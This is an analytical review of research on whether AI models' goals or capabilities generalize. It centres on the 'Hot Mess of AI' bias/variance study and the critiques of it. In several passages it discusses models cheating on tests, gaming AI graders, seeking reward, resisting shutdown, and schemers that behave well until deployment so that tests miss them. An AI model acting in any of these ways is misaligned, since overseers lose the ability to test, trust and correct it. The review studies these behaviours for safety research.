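The choice of models also matters, because companies differ in how much they invest in alignment, and one that invests more is likely to improve on many tests at once. Petrova and Burden's sample includes these differences, but a sample of OpenAI models doesn't. Alignment in their sample also had a correlation of 0.72 with capability, so the common factor may partly reflect how advanced a model is. The link between capability and safety seems weaker within single companies, where *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found correlations that varied in sign and averaged near zero.

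Differences in release date also inflate the capability figures. Older models do badly on nearly every test and newer ones do well, which makes any two tests look related. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main capability factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation the tests had in common from 74.5% to about 60%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. On four benchmarks, that share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later reasoning models, of which there were only four.

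Capability scores probably rise together more than alignment scores, but the gap between 0.107 and 0.79 exaggerates the difference. A fairer comparison would use the same models for both. Even that wouldn't measure generalization, because developers train models on many skills at once, so scores can rise together without one skill improving another. Conversely, rewarding a few traits in 5% of the training data raised most alignment scores together, even though those scores were only weakly related across OpenAI's released models.

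## Reasoning models on hard tasks: a wrong goal or an unsteady one

A test score shows how often a model fails, but not whether it fails in the same way each time. A system that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same mistakes. If its mistakes change from one attempt to the next, it probably isn't pursuing any goal very well. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compared how often reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, fail in each of these ways.

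### The same mistake or a new one

The researchers gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues calculated variance as a share of the total error. A share of 0 means the model always fails in the same way.

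In programming tasks, automatic tests check the model's code. If a model fails a test in a fraction f of its attempts, the squared bias for that test is f² and the variance is f(1 − f), which add up to f. Suppose two models each fail an average of 40% of the tests on a task with ten tests. One always fails the same four tests, and the other fails each of the ten at random in 40% of its attempts.

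| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same four tests | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails every test 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |

The second model's failures are entirely random, yet its variance share is only 60%. When failures are entirely random, the share is always 1 minus the failure rate, so it would rise to 90% if the model improved and failed only 10% of the time. A rising share therefore doesn't always mean that a model has become more erratic.

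### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, the general exam MMLU, and real software problems from SWE-bench. They also asked the models about topics such as their willingness to be shut down.

On all of these, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had a much higher variance share but was about as accurate. The share's dependence on failure rate doesn't explain the overall trend either, because models fail more often on harder questions, and more failures would lower the share if they were purely random.

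Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one question about being disconnected on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical. Still, Soares's argument about constraints requires a model with a settled aim of avoiding shutdown, and such a model would presumably answer more steadily unless it was hiding that aim.

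Setting the models to reason more lowered the variance share slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it far more. The average of eight independent attempts has one-eighth the variance of a single attempt and the same bias, so for the second model in the table, the share would fall from 60% to 16%. But an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

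Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones had a lower variance share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Part of that rise could come from larger models failing less often. The length of the reasoning predicted the share better than model size did.

The paper also includes a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains their behavior. The more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent. This is weak evidence about AI, and it's not very reassuring. One commenter on the paper pointed out that Google is probably less coherent than it was with ten employees, but much more capable.

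### Networks that imitate an optimizer

One experiment asked directly whether a network learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue that objective reliably. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy a hand-written optimizer, which walks downhill on a bowl-shaped surface:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b)$$

Here x is the current position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point of the bowl, and A sets the bowl's shape. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend. The optimizer takes small steps of fixed length.

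The researchers recorded 20,000 of its walks, each 4,096 steps long. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, with both written as strings of digits. Each network then generated walks of 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Every step started where the network's last one had ended, so small errors could build up.

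In this experiment, bias is the distance from the average end point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance is the spread of the end points. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models "first learn the right objective before being reliable optimizers". This is the reverse of the order in Soares's argument, where a system becomes reliably skilled while its goal is still wrong.

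However, "first" here means at a smaller size, not earlier in training, because the comparison is between finished networks. Each network also always took the same path from a given starting point, so the variance is between starting points, not repeated attempts. This makes low bias hard to interpret. If the starting points were spread evenly around the bottom of the bowl, a network that never moved would have almost no bias, because its end points would average to the bottom. The largest networks followed the optimizer's path almost perfectly, so they had clearly learned where to go, but low bias in a weaker network could mean very little.

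A more basic problem is that the training offered no proxy goal that the network could learn instead of the right one. Every example demonstrated the right objective, and the test used the same bowl. Researchers could test whether capabilities generalize further than goals by training networks on many bowls whose lowest point is always to the right of the start, then moving the lowest point to the left. A network that kept moving smoothly to the right would have failed in the same way as the CoinRun agent. The existing experiment is good evidence that it is hard to learn to pursue a goal reliably over thousands of steps, even when the goal is simple and unambiguous.

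### Errors are not goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they couldn't stay on the path, not because they had a different goal. Similarly, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a benchmark's chemistry question 30 times has probably learned something false, but its error counts as bias.

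A steady goal can also produce varied errors. If a programming agent always tried to pass its tests by cheating but found a different cheat each time, different tests would fail on each attempt, and much of the error would count as variance. Real agents vary in this way to some extent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time they attempt a task, but in a different order.

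In the discussion of the critique, one author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. Another defended the main result by arguing that measured trends in the types of error are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The critic also thought the paper had ruled out deceptive systems by assumption. An author replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. But that is true only if the schemer acts during the test, since one that behaved well until it was deployed would make no errors to measure.

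Another LessWrong post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that most of the variance comes from models losing track of important information during long tasks. The model's values would be intact, but an instruction it read thousands of words earlier would no longer affect its decision. This is a conjecture, but the post proposes testing it by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the model corrects itself. If it usually does, the variance in long tasks is mostly a failure of skill, and the model's goal has generalized better than its ability to keep track of that goal.

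### If the random errors disappear

The models in these experiments are more than a year old, and random errors may shrink as models improve, as Hägele and colleagues expect. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Greater capability should reduce both the first kind of bias and the variance, but it won't correct a badly chosen objective.

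In a hypothetical example, flawed feedback has taught a model to always fail the same 3% of tests, and it randomly fails each of the other tests 30% of the time. Its total error is 32%, and variance makes up 63% of that. If the random failure rate drops to 1%, the total error falls to 4% and the variance share to 24%, so the model is far better but most of its remaining error is consistent.

Some recent models may already be closer to this second case. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but the behavior resembles that of the model Qi and colleagues deliberately trained to seek reward. In both cases, the likely cause is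 what training rewarded. Such errors support Bushnaq's argument about flawed feedback more than the claim that goals fail to generalize after correct feedback.

Commenters on the critique also pointed out that AI companies want models to work steadily on long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal error in 1% of its steps will finish a 500-step task less than 1% of the time, so companies have to reduce random errors to sell agents for such work. One of the paper's authors replied that companies try to reduce total error and don't care whether what remains is bias or variance. That is a fair point about their intentions, but random errors are often easier to remove because they show up as differences between repeated runs of the same task, while a consistent error appears in every run.

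A rare consistent error may matter more than frequent random ones. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the critic sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals. The author thought such a model would be much safer, because an unintended goal would be unlikely to last from one moment to the next.

Lasting goals matter because serious plans take many steps. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 particular wrong actions in a row, and an agent takes a wrong action at random in one step out of ten. Even if every wrong action happened to be the one the plan needed, the agent would complete the plan by accident about once in 10²⁰ attempts. An agent that was trying to carry out the plan could succeed on its first attempt. But a single random error can sometimes be enough to do great harm. Hägele and colleagues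 give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

### How evenly skill carries over

Random errors also complicate the other half of the claim, that capabilities generalize widely. At their best, they clearly do. For example, Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so no model could have copied the proof from its training data.

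The proof is in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. A system that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts has still proved the theorem, because the software rejects the other 999. Such a proof is evidence of what a model can do at its best, but not of how often it does it.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models do tasks that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

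Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also makes models look somewhat worse than they are on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. Still, the best five models could do the tasks, but not every time. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

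Saying that capabilities generalize can therefore mean that a model's best attempts succeed in new situations, or that its ordinary attempts do. Soares's forecast requires ordinary attempts to succeed fairly often, because a system that threatened the world would have to act where no software rejects its failed attempts. The system could make up for some unreliability by checking its own work, as Bushnaq's model does with the bridge simulation, but only if it could notice its mistakes. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about what was in a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text.
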